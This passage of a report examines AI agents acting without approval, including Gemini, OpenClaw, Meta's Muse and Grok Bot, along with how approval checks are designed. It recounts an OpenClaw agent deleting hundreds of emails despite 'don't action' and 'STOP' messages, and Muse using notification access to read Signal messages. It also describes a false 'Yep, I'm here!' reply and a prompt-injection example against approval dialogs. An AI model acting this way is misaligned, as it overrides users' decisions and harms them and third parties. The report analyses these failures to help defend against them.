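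South Korea's president raised the worry within three months. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* reports that on April 27, 2026, Lee Jae-myung told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he often used Gemini but had heard that it sometimes did things nobody had instructed it to do, and asked whether this was a bug. Hassabis replied that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products, can go in a slightly different direction when instructions are imprecise, and that guardrails are essential. Neither man mentioned the declaration in the reported exchange. Imprecise instructions could account for the email above, but they don't explain the Korean text well if, as the user maintained, there was no instruction to send anything.

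No South Korean regulator appears to have opened an inquiry into the text, but the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has looked at AI agents more generally. In March it warned that an agent's authority could expand unintentionally as the agent links several services, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026). Digital Today reported that the commission also set up a consultative body with 37 experts and planned to prepare standards in June for how agents process personal data.

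## OpenClaw: messages sent with no approval, and an instruction to ask that was lost

The dispute in the Gemini complaints is mostly about whether the user said yes. But Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had an agent that apparently never asked for his approval.

Boyd started experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, at the end of January 2026. At first he had it email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to Apple's iMessage. Boyd said it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged other contacts at random (*OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, The Star, reprinting a Bloomberg story from February 4). He concluded that the software "wasn't buggy. It was dangerous", and wrote his own security patches for it.

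Peter Steinberger, a programmer, released OpenClaw, also called Clawdbot and Moltbot, in November 2025. People run it on their own computers and connect it to their existing accounts, such as WhatsApp, Discord or email. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to take the initiative without waiting for a prompt. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously and passes messages between the chat apps, the language model and the model's tools. Every 30 minutes by default, the model reads a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing, according to United Nations University's *the lobster in the machine*.

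On an iPhone, someone would have had to press Send for each of Boyd's 500 messages. Once OpenClaw has permission to read a Mac's message database and a separate permission to control the Messages app, it can send texts from the Mac without anyone pressing Send.

### How an agent can end up answering itself

Neither Boyd nor Steinberger appears to have given a technical cause. A message loop may well have caused most of the 500 messages, though this is a guess.

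An agent connected to a chat app normally answers every message it receives. This works as long as people write those messages. If the other side also replies automatically, or if the agent receives its own messages as new ones, each answer triggers another. At one message every ten seconds, a loop would pass 500 messages in under an hour and a half.

OpenClaw had a fault of this type. When people text their own number, the Messages database can hold two copies of the text, one marked as sent and the other as received. The Gateway ignored the sent copy but could treat the received one as a new request. A code change from March 2026, *fix(imessage): dedupe reflected self-chat duplicates*, makes the software keep a record of each sent message for ten seconds and discard a received copy with the same conversation, text and timestamp. The change doesn't mention Boyd, and the code already had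 other defences against loops.

A filter like this doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each message triggers another with probability *r*. The expected length of the chain, counting the first message, is

1 / (1 − *r*)

With no filter, *r* is 1 and the chain never ends. A filter that catches nine echoes in ten reduces *r* to 0.1 and the average chain to about 1.1 messages. But that assumes the filter misses echoes at random. A filter that compares texts will miss every echo if the chat app changes the line breaks in each message. The March fix standardises line breaks before comparing. A limit on messages per minute is cruder, but it works even when the software can't detect an echo.

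A loop through Boyd's own number would not explain the messages to other people. His wife may have been in a separate loop, in which the agent answered her texts and she kept writing back to ask what was going on. Some of the other contacts may have texted Boyd and received an answer from the agent.

The half-hourly checks could also have sent some of the messages. Until late February, messages from these checks went by default to a destination called "last", presumably the most recent conversation. Version 2026.2.24 changed the default to "none" and stopped these messages from going to direct chats at all, with "leakage/spam" given as the reason in the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The earlier behavior could account for a stray message or two to a contact, but not for most of the 500, at least at the default interval, because 48 checks a day would take more than ten days to produce that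 many.

### Messages that no model wrote

OpenClaw can also text people without using the language model. In February 2026, Michael Gu, who runs the cryptocurrency site Boxmining, woke up to find that his agent had been messaging his girlfriend on WhatsApp. Gu (2026) writes in *My OpenClaw Randomly Messaged My Girlfriend* that he had moved the agent from WhatsApp to Discord but had left his WhatsApp details in a settings file and the agent's session on WhatsApp's list of linked devices. The Gateway therefore reconnected to WhatsApp and sent his girlfriend a pairing request whenever she texted him.

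OpenClaw uses pairing to keep strangers from giving the agent orders. OpenClaw's *Pairing* explains that the software sends an eight-character code to anyone it doesn't recognise and withholds their message from the model until the owner approves them. This makes sense for an agent with its own phone number. But if the agent uses the owner's personal number, everyone who writes to the owner is also writing to the agent, so the "unknown sender" who receives a code may be the owner's girlfriend.

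The Gateway sends the code under a fixed rule, in wording that a programmer chose in advance. Telling Gu's agent to ask before texting would have made no difference, because the model played no part in sending the code. Removing the old settings fixed the problem.

OpenClaw's *Security and access control*, a page of common questions, answers "No" to "WhatsApp: will it message my contacts?" and then explains that unknown senders get a pairing code. Gu's case, in which OpenClaw messaged Gu's girlfriend, seems to contradict that answer.

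Pairing codes could explain some of the messages to Boyd's other contacts, but not the 500 messages. OpenClaw sends each sender about one code per hour, a limit its documentation already included in early February. At that rate, two people would need more than ten days to receive 500 codes between them, and Bloomberg published Boyd's story within about a week of the snow.

According to the same page of questions, OpenClaw sends messages only as replies to chats it receives or when the user explicitly triggers a send. In the Gemini app, an answer appears on the user's own screen, and sending a text is a separate action. But when OpenClaw answers a chat on the owner's iMessage account, the answer is a text to another person, so a confirmation step that covers only explicit sends would let it go out without approval.

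### The instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, did tell her agent to ask first, but it deleted emails anyway. Although her case involved no texts, many people would give the same instruction to an agent with access to their messages.

On February 23, Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident. She had told OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows a command with the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a keep list. At 6:00, Yue asked from her phone what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The deletions continued until she ran to her Mac mini and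 shut down the processes there. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary.

Compaction is necessary because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. A token is a piece of text averaging about four characters in English. For a model with a limit of 200,000 tokens, compaction would start at 150,000 under the rules in OpenClaw's *Compaction*, though those rules may have changed since Yue's case. If each email takes up 500 tokens, a test inbox of 40 emails uses only 20,000, while a real inbox would trigger compaction after about 300 emails.

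OpenClaw then has a model summarise the older part of the conversation, and replaces that part with the summary. It keeps the recent messages word for word. The full conversation remains on the computer's disk, but from then on the model works from the summary and the recent messages.

An instruction at the start of a task is in the older part, so it survives only if the summary includes it. Here is an invented summary of a job like Yue's:

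> The user wants help clearing a large inbox. So far, 280 emails have been reviewed. The emails to keep are tax documents, travel bookings, and anything from family. The suggested deletions are newsletters and old notifications.

The summary omits the condition that nothing should happen until the user agrees, though every statement in it is true and most people would call it a good summary. Without that condition, a model reading it could reasonably take the deletions as the next step. The keep list in Yue's screenshot fits this pattern, since it suggests the agent still had some of its earlier work after losing the restriction.

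This is only Yue's own diagnosis, and TechCrunch could not independently verify what had happened, according to Powered by AI's repost of its story, *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026). TechCrunch suggested that the agent may have gone back to its instructions from the test inbox. Yue had previously removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

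Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. Those messages were new, so they should not have been lost in a summary. The model may have ignored them or never received them. OpenClaw could queue incoming messages while the agent was busy, and working through a huge inbox could keep it busy for a long time.

### A rule in the conversation and a rule in the software

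Yue's rule existed only as an instruction to the model. A model that overlooks such an instruction once may wrongly delete one batch of emails, but if the instruction disappears from the context, every later action is unprotected. The agent had worked well on a small inbox for weeks, but this was poor evidence about the risk because the small inbox probably never triggered compaction.

After the deletions, the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. Saving the rule in a file, which several people also recommended to Yue, is an improvement because the software can load it again after compaction. But like the first rule, it works only if the model follows it.

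Yue's agent was deleting her email by running commands on the computer, and OpenClaw's software could already block such commands until the user approved them. Yue doesn't mention in her quoted posts whether she had set this up, but the commands evidently ran without waiting for her approval.

By July 2026, users could also turn on approval requests that arrive through iMessage. A thumbs-up allows the action once and a thumbs-down refuses it, and the Gateway accepts these only from people on a list of approvers. Because the Gateway stores the pending request itself, compaction can't remove it. The iMessage guide describes these requests for commands and plugins, without mentioning ordinary texts, so they might not have helped Boyd. (Meta's Muse also checks approvals with a separate program.)

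Such checks can have faults. Version 2026.2.24 fixed one in which the approval request could show a misleading version of the command that the computer was about to run. People may also pay less attention when they face many requests that are nearly all harmless, a problem called approval fatigue. Asking Yue about each of several hundred emails would have risked this.

### What OpenClaw changed, and whose fault it was

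Version 2026.2.24 came out within about two days of Yue's post. It made "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" stop the agent, even in capitals with exclamation marks. The release notes don't name her, but the phrases clearly resemble her messages. The software checks for these phrases itself, so stopping no longer depends on how the model interprets them. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "Do not do that, those are my tax emails" would presumably not stop the agent.

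The compaction process now protects the user's messages better. When a conversation is too long to summarise in full, the software reserves a quarter of the summariser's input, or about 40,000 characters, for the user's older messages. Yue's instruction was about 100 characters long. The software also keeps a copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions. This would probably have preserved her condition, which was part of the request. A standing rule from last week, such as "never text my boss without asking", is not part of the current request and may be more easily lost.

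The OpenClaw project acknowledges that older details and pending requests can still be lost during compaction. The software warns the user when it detects a degraded summary, but routine compaction is silent by default. The invented summary above might well be treated as routine, in which case the user would get no warning by default.

Steinberger responded to Boyd's story by saying that the main security breaches come from users not reading OpenClaw's guidelines. He told Bloomberg that the project was unfinished, that no set-up is "perfectly secure", and that he meant it for technically skilled people who understand the risks. He is partly right, since Boyd chose to connect an experimental program to his iMessage account, and OpenClaw's documentation advises against giving it full autonomy over personal messages. But Boyd is a software engineer and Yue works in AI safety, so they are close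 to the users Steinberger had in mind. And although Boyd accepted some risk of unwanted messages by giving OpenClaw access to iMessage, that hardly means he wanted any of the 500.

The argument is even weaker against Yue, who called her own error a "rookie mistake". OpenClaw recommends letting the agent draft text messages "while you approve before sending", and Yue had asked for much the same arrangement with her email. The recommendation doesn't specify whether to set this up by telling the model or by changing a setting in the Gateway. A user who only tells the model would be relying on the kind of rule that failed Yue.

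## Meta's Muse: approvals checked by a separate program

Meta, Summer Yue's employer, launched its own agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026, about six months after she lost her emails. People downloaded it more than 10 million times in about ten weeks. Users chat with it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can send emails, buy things, negotiate and, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), call customer service. It keeps working after the user closes the app.

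Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated private computer) in Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel, a second program on the same machine, approves it. Unlike Yue's instruction to ask first, this check is in software that the model doesn't control.

### How Sentinel decides

If a user asks Muse to email someone, Muse writes the email and tries to send it. A separate program called Sentinel then allows the email, blocks it or asks the user to approve it, according to *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026).

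Sentinel looks for an existing permission that covers the action. David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta, said at the launch that such a permission can come from the user or the system. Some permissions may therefore be Meta's defaults, which the user never chose. If Sentinel finds no such permission, it can show the user a dialog describing what Muse is about to do.

The dialog goes to the user without passing through the model, to defend against prompt injection. For example, hidden text on a web page might cause Muse to email a bank statement to a stranger. If Muse also wrote the approval request, the same text could make it write something harmless-sounding, such as "Save this document?"

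Muse can't easily tamper with Sentinel either. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta, explains that Muse runs in a sealed compartment of the virtual machine and that even full control of the compartment wouldn't give it control of the rest. The user's passwords and the security programs are outside the compartment. Sheasha still expects Muse to make mistakes. Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who finds a prompt injection that succeeds against a single user.

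### What the design fixes, and what it can't

This would have helped with several of the failures above. Compaction can't erase a rule that Sentinel stores. If only the dialog's buttons count as approval, Muse can't treat "Why would you send that?" as a yes, or send a letter to the landlord because a novelist said "yes" about a character. Muse also shows users an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, which should make disputes easier to settle than the one in South Korea.

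But Sentinel compares an action with the user's permissions, which can differ from what the user wants. If the user has given Muse standing permission to send email, that permission also covers an email to the wrong Mina. And if Sentinel does ask for approval, the user may give it without reading the request.

These two weaknesses pull in opposite directions. Let *c* be the share of unwanted actions that an existing permission already covers, and *a* the share of the others that the user approves anyway. If Sentinel blocks none of them outright, the share that gets through is

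*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

As an invented example, suppose a cautious user's permissions cover 5% of unwanted actions and the user wrongly approves 2% of the rest. About 7% then get through. If broader permissions cover 60%, about 61% get through, even though the user is just as careful with each dialog. If the user instead grants no permissions, Sentinel asks about everything. But if the constant requests make the user careless and *a* rises to 20%, then 20% get through, which is more than the original 7%.

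Meta's executives told Axios they were mindful of approval fatigue. Muse therefore asks before taking sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorised them. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The difficulty is deciding which actions are sensitive. Meta's launch post gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples, but doesn't mention telling a stranger where the user lives.

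### The keyboard sale

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the sale as an experiment. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer the address and arranged a pickup, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026). Within a day, the buyer arrived outside Robb's building late at night, and Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

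Robb was out when the buyer arrived. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*, the buyer had driven for half an hour, waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Robb learned about the visit from Muse afterwards.

After Robb posted screenshots, Singleton replied on X that he had contacted Robb privately to investigate. He added that Meta had investigated similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Google responded similarly to the South Korean complaint. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Singleton's reply didn't explain what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots didn't show that Muse had overstepped a permission.

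Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) explained what had happened. Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to send Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always", so it sent later replies without asking. After reviewing the activity with Meta, Robb said he had learned that this permission covered a reply template containing his address. He had thought Muse would ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

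Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb doesn't seem to dispute that. Robb and Meta agree that he tapped "Allow Always" but disagree about how much he was agreeing to, whereas in the South Korean case the user and Google disagreed about whether the user had said yes. Most of the public information about the review comes from Robb, but his account is more believable because it includes his own part in what went wrong.

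The outcome also makes Singleton's first reply less reassuring. Even if the software followed a setting, the user may not have understood it. If Muse "correctly asked for permission" in Robb's case, the earlier reports that Meta dismissed could have involved the same misunderstanding.

### What one approval covered

Selling a keyboard involves several decisions, and a seller who is happy to delegate one of them may want to keep another.

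| Decision | What Robb had done | What he might still have wanted to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the keyboard | Asked Muse to handle inquiries | Probably nothing |
| Accept an offer | Allowed Marketplace messages | Whether the price was high enough |
| Give out the address | Supplied it as the pickup location and allowed messages | Which buyer should get it, and when |
| Arrange a pickup | Allowed Marketplace messages | Whether he would be home |
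| Tell the buyer that he was there | Allowed Marketplace messages | Whether it was true |

Meta's case is strongest on the address. A buyer eventually needs the pickup location, so Robb must have expected Muse to give it to somebody. Its case is much weaker on the time of the visit, because Robb had apparently not told Muse when he would be home. It's also hard to see how permission to send replies could include permission to send false ones. The model's "Yep, I'm here!" was a mistake, and Sentinel let it through because it was a Marketplace message like the others.

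All five decisions reached Sentinel as messages. Muse can accept a price, reveal an address and invite someone over just by sending messages, so permission to send messages covers all of it. Robb needed a limit on what the messages could commit him to. The narrower permissions that Meta advertises, limited to one week or one transaction, might not have helped much, because the buyer came within a day and everything happened in the sale of one keyboard.

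That is harder to build. Software can easily recognise a Marketplace message, but recognising that "Sure, come by at nine" is an invitation requires a model, which will sometimes be wrong. Detecting the address is easier, because Muse already had it and a program can search each outgoing message for it. If Muse sent 40 replies about a keyboard and three contained the address, the user would be asked to approve only those three, few enough for most people to read. In Robb's case, one of those requests would probably have shown him that a buyer was about to learn where he lived.

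According to Robb, Meta plans to make the Marketplace permission request clearer. This should help if the new wording mentions offers, addresses and visits. But a user in a hurry may still tap "Allow Always", and a separate request before each pickup would protect that user better.

After the visit, Robb told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. Unless Sentinel enforces this instruction, it is the same kind of safeguard that failed for Yue.

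The buyer, who hadn't approved anything, lost an evening because of a setting on someone else's phone. He probably thought Robb was writing the messages, since they came from Robb's account.

### Permission to read notifications, used for Signal

Robb knew he had let Muse send Marketplace messages, but some Meta employees were surprised to find that Muse could read apps they had never connected to it.

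For the Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, published on November 18, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse doing things its users did not want. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team building Muse. One employee wrote that Muse, on her personal phone, had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She called this "an extreme privacy violation" and said she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps.

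A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages so nobody can read them in transit, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt them to display them. If the phone shows the text in a notification, any app with access to notifications can read it. Muse therefore didn't need to break Signal's encryption or connect to Signal.

To reproduce this, Reuters enlisted people from Signal and the AI Now Institute, which researches how AI affects society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages. On an Android phone, it got them from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility settings, which Apple provides to help people with disabilities operate their computers. In both tests, Muse bypassed the Connector tool, Meta's usual way of linking Muse to a service, and relied on permissions from its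 initial set-up.

The testers asked for the messages, whereas the employee said her reminder came unprompted. The tests make her account more plausible because they show that Muse could read Signal this way, but they don't show how often it does so without a request.

Meta promises that people choose which apps Muse connects to and exactly how much access it gets. But notification access covers any notification the phone displays, including messages from apps the user installs later. Signal wasn't on the list of connectors, so a user who checked the list could reasonably have concluded that Muse couldn't read Signal messages.

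This kind of access can also let an agent act. Android lets an app with notification access press the buttons in a notification, which can include a reply button, and a program with accessibility access on a Mac can click and type in other apps. The employee complained only that Muse had read a message, but someone who grants these permissions so that Muse can keep them informed may also be giving it a way to write to their contacts. Muse might then be able to send a message without asking, depending on whether Sentinel treats a tap on the user's own phone as an action that needs approval.

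### Meta's reply

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the examples "isolated incidents" and told Reuters that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. In Ma's *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (2026), Meta said that Android users must opt in to notification access, which other apps can also request. It said that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. Meta also said that employees have different versions of Muse from the public.

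An opt-in is hard to reconcile with the colleague's remark that the permission was on by default. The employees' version may have worked differently, or set-up may have presented notification access as a routine step that people accepted and forgot. The second explanation would fit the colleague's statement that she didn't recall being asked.

Even if every user did opt in, Meta's answer only partly addresses the complaint. A user can agree to notification access without agreeing that Muse may read a sister's Signal messages and bring them up later. The second confirmation on a Mac makes accidental approval less likely, but it doesn't help people foresee what Muse will do with the access. Veronica Rivera, who studies privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list". Android and macOS check only whether the agent has access, not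 whether it is using that access for a task the user gave it.

Many of the other posts described strange messages Muse had sent to its own users. One employee, who used Muse for fishing weather and tides, received balances for a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him someone else's information. Others received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made or products they hadn't ordered.

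Roberts said that many of these apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Ma said that a member of Meta's AI team had traced them to built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the balances and other sensitive details or taken them from other people's accounts.

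Hallucination seems the more likely explanation, because each user's data sits on a separate virtual machine and language models readily invent precise figures. Sheasha notes, however, that some data has to leave the virtual machine for the model to process it, so the separation isn't complete. If Muse invented the balances, nobody's bank details leaked, but it still sent messages that users hadn't requested, because Meta had prompted it to start conversations. OpenClaw's half-hourly checks carry a similar risk. An invented balance confuses the user who receives it, and could do more harm in a message to someone else.

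Apple responded in the week of the Reuters investigation by changing its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data. A limit in the operating system works even if the agent's maker disagrees with the user about what the user agreed to. In late September, the Freedom of the Press Foundation highlighted a report by an *Inc.* magazine columnist that Muse had read messages in his Mac's Messages app without his explicit permission. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what Muse does.

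Users who discover that Muse can read their notifications can turn that access off, but this protects only later messages. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

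## Agents that speak on the phone for the user

In November 2026, Meta let all paying Muse subscribers in the United States have Muse phone businesses and do the talking. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) lists restaurants, insurers and cable companies among the businesses Muse can call.

Holding a phone conversation for the user is a much bigger job than dialling. If Gemini dials the wrong Mina, the user is on the line and can apologise. An agent that speaks for the user can also call the wrong number, and once somebody answers, it can reveal private details or agree to a price while the user is doing something else.

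Some services handle only part of a call. Android Central's *Google brings a bit of Pixel call magic to more Android phones* describes Talk to a Live Representative, a Google feature that dials a business, works through the automated menus and waits on hold. When a human representative answers, Google rings the user, who takes over, so the software has no chance to agree to anything on the user's behalf.

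### What the current services allow

Google's full version is Call for Me, which it launched on September 24 as an early preview for Pixel 11 owners in the United States with a paid Gemini subscription. It reached Pixel 10 phones in November. *Pixel 11 starts testing ‘Call for Me’* (Li, 2026) compares it to Duplex, an earlier Google system for phoning businesses. Gemini calls from the user's own number. The user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point, according to *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026). Chen (2026) reports in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* that the user has to step in if the call involves a payment or health information, because Gemini can't handle either.

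Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, can call private individuals as well as US businesses. Its user contract, Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* (Cursor is a coding tool from the same company), allows calls only to people who have agreed to hear from the user, and makes the user responsible for getting that agreement. Customers must also agree to receive calls that Grok Bot makes for other customers. Someone who accepted the terms without reading them could get a call from an acquaintance's agent months later and not remember agreeing to it.

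Grok Bot tells the person it calls that it is a virtual assistant acting for the user, and the user is not allowed to turn this disclosure off. At first it called from temporary numbers, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). A newer version, available by December 4, can use the user's own verified number. The user must approve each call before it starts, and can then read a live transcript, join in or hang up, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*.

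Less is clear about Muse. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that a September announcement to Meta's staff promised a transcript and a summary after each call. These would help a user find a mistake, but too late to stop it. Keverenge mentions live transcripts and a way to take over the call for Google's feature, but neither for Muse. Keverenge also doesn't say what users approve before Muse or Gemini dials, or whether either introduces itself as an AI. Whether they do also matters for the law on AI voices in calls.

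The restriction to US businesses applies to Muse's built-in feature, but users can also connect Muse to outside phone services. *Meta Muse*, a guide from one such service, Bland, explains how to give Muse its own phone number for calls and texts. Users who do this may be able to have Muse call people the built-in feature doesn't cover.

### Why a call is harder to approve than a text

A confirmation step can show the user every word of a text before the agent sends it, but it can show only the number and purpose of a call, because the agent decides what to say as the other person responds. A user who approves "Call Luigi's and book a table for Friday" is approving the goal and leaving the wording to the agent.

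A script wouldn't help much, since the user would still be approving only half of a conversation. The restaurant's answers create choices that didn't exist when the user tapped the button. As an invented example, suppose that a call involves eight small decisions, and that the user's instructions have a 90% chance of covering each one, independently of the others. The chance that they cover all eight is

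0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So 57% of such calls would reach at least one decision that the user hadn't addressed, even though the instructions were quite thorough.

The agent can stop and ask the user to confirm, but unlike a text, which can wait all afternoon for confirmation, a call keeps someone waiting on the line. A busy restaurant host might wait 20 seconds. In that time the user has to notice the request, read enough of the transcript to understand it, and decide. Much of the point of having an agent wait on hold is that the user can put the phone away, and a user who has done so won't answer.

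Google's Call Screen, a feature for incoming calls, gives the user closer control when used manually. The user reads a live transcript of what the caller says and chooses replies, according to Google's *7 ways Pixel Call Assist helps you manage and screen calls*. This works for finding out who is calling and why, but on a long call to a cable company, choosing every reply would take about as much attention as talking.

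A live transcript without that control shows the user a mistake at about the moment the other person hears it. Software like Sentinel can hold an email until the user approves it, but holding each sentence of a phone call would fill the call with silences. Often the user can correct the mistake ("Sorry, I meant Saturday"). But if the agent has told a receptionist why the user needs to see a doctor, the user can't take that back, and if it has accepted a two-year contract, getting out of it may depend on the company. Cursor warns in its terms that approval controls "do not reverse completed actions".

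### Booking a table

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four at seven on Friday, and approves the call. The host has nothing at seven but offers 6:15 or 8:45. The earlier table must be free by eight. The restaurant also requires a deposit of $25 a person, which it keeps if the party cancels on Friday. The host then asks whether anyone has allergies.

| What comes up | Limit that would settle it | When the agent needs a new approval |
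|---|---|---|
| Tables only at 6:15 and 8:45 | "Any time from 6:00 to 8:00" allows the first | The user mentioned only seven o'clock |
| The 6:15 table has to be free by 8:00 | "We need at least two hours" rules it out | The user didn't say how long the dinner would last |
| A $100 deposit that the user could lose | "No deposits" rules it out; "up to $100, even if we might lose it" allows it | The user didn't mention money, or gave an amount without considering cancellation |
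| A card number for the deposit | "Use this card for this booking", if the agent can pay | The user named no card; with Gemini, the user has to take over anyway |
| A question about allergies | "Tell them that one of us can't eat nuts" | The user didn't say what the agent may reveal |

Approving the call doesn't settle any of this. It shows that the user wanted dinner at that restaurant, and perhaps that they would readily have accepted a table at 6:45. If the agent takes the 6:15 table and pays the deposit, the company could truthfully say that the user approved the call, much as Meta could say that Matt Robb had allowed Muse to send Marketplace messages.

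Setting limits for each decision separately can also produce a bad result. Suppose the user had allowed any time from six to eight and a deposit of up to $100, but hadn't thought about how long the table would be free. The offer of 6:15 is within both limits, so the agent accepts it. Yet the user might risk $100 for a relaxed dinner at seven but not for a rushed one at 6:15. People rarely spell out such trade-offs beforehand because they don't know which ones will come up.

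Limits that forbid something are usually safer than limits that permit it. A limit such as "no deposits" works whatever the amount or the cancellation terms, and at worst, the user will probably have to find another restaurant. Grok Bot behaved roughly this way in a call to the internet provider Comcast. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) relays the account of the call that technology creator Peter Yang shared on November 3. The bot spent about 25 minutes on the phone, turned down three attempts to sell Yang extra services, and used a competitor's offer to negotiate a lower price. It then stopped to get his approval before accepting the final terms. Yang reported saving nearly $500 a year.

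The bot had little need to ask Yang about the three refusals, which left him no worse off than before the call, but accepting the new terms would have bound him. I'm wary of concluding much more from one successful call that a user chose to publish. It isn't clear whether Grok Bot asked by default or because Yang had told it to, and its terms of service leave customers to set their own approval requirements and spending limits.

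An agent that needs the user's approval can sometimes end the call and get it before calling back. It could ask the restaurant to hold the 6:15 table for 15 minutes, then send the user the time, the deposit and the cancellation terms in writing. As with a text, the user would be approving something already written and would have time to read it. Some restaurants would refuse to hold the table, and the user might lose it. Hembree gives similar advice for bills, telling users to require approval before the bot accepts anything and to get the final agreement in writing.

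### The people who made some of Muse's calls

On September 16, Meta executives announced on X that they were expanding Muse's test of calls to US businesses. Six days later, Koebler reported, citing internal posts, that staff had learned Muse could also hand a request to "a trained human agent, who places the call and works it through". Meta was testing the human callers on its own employees and had told them to keep the product confidential. It was unclear how often a person made the call instead of the AI.

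The announcement told employees that some callers were human, but employees did not necessarily know whether a person or an AI would make a particular call. One employee said a tester learned only after a call that a person had made it, and worried about the information they had shared on the assumption that an AI would be calling.

That tester may well have wanted the call, and it may have gone fine, but agreeing to let software use information is different from agreeing to let a contractor hear it, especially if the call is to a doctor. Meta assured employees that the contractors had a lot of training in keeping data secure. An employee objected that training isn't a security mechanism, and another comment urged Meta to at least let users choose whether a person could make their calls. A choice before each call would have been better, because a user might accept a human caller for a haircut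 but not for a medical appointment.

It is less clear what the callers told the businesses. A restaurant employee who heard a human voice would have had little reason to suspect that an AI agent was involved. This probably made little difference to the restaurant, and a human caller may even have helped, since a person can tell when to check with the customer about a deposit. The arrangement is riskier for the user, because any limits they set for Muse protect them only if Muse passes those limits on to the contractor and the contractor follows them.

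The test took place before Meta opened calling to all paying subscribers. Keverenge's article on the November release doesn't mention human callers, so it is unclear whether Meta still uses them.

### Evidence of unwanted calls

Accounts of these agents' real calls are weak evidence of how often the calls go wrong. Yang was pleased with his call. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, who does AI research at Meta, wrote that Muse had waited on hold, spoken to a representative and solved his problem. People are more likely to share a call that saved them money than one that went badly, and neither man's post indicates how many calls the agents make.

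Gemini's reported attempt to call South Korea's human rights commission is closer to an unwanted call, but it came months before Call for Me existed. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that Ido Hoorvitch, a security researcher at NewCore, raised a more general concern about Grok Bot taking unapproved actions in the background, apparently by design. This is a reason to find out whether software enforces the approval that Grok now requests before each call, or the model is only instructed to ask. It doesn't show that Grok has called anyone without approval.

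Many mistakes may also go unnoticed. A business gets plenty of confused calls and has little reason to report one more, and a user who doesn't read the transcript may not learn of a wrong booking until they arrive at the restaurant. Keverenge reports that Google is exploring whether Gemini could call a user's friends and family. Unwanted calls to friends would probably be noticed sooner, because a friend who gets a strange call from the user's number can call back to ask about it.

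## How well people review approval requests: Anthropic's measurements

A confirmation step protects people only if they read each request and refuse the ones they don't want. The companies behind Gemini, Muse and Grok Bot don't appear to have published figures on how often users do this. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, and concern its coding agent, Claude Code.

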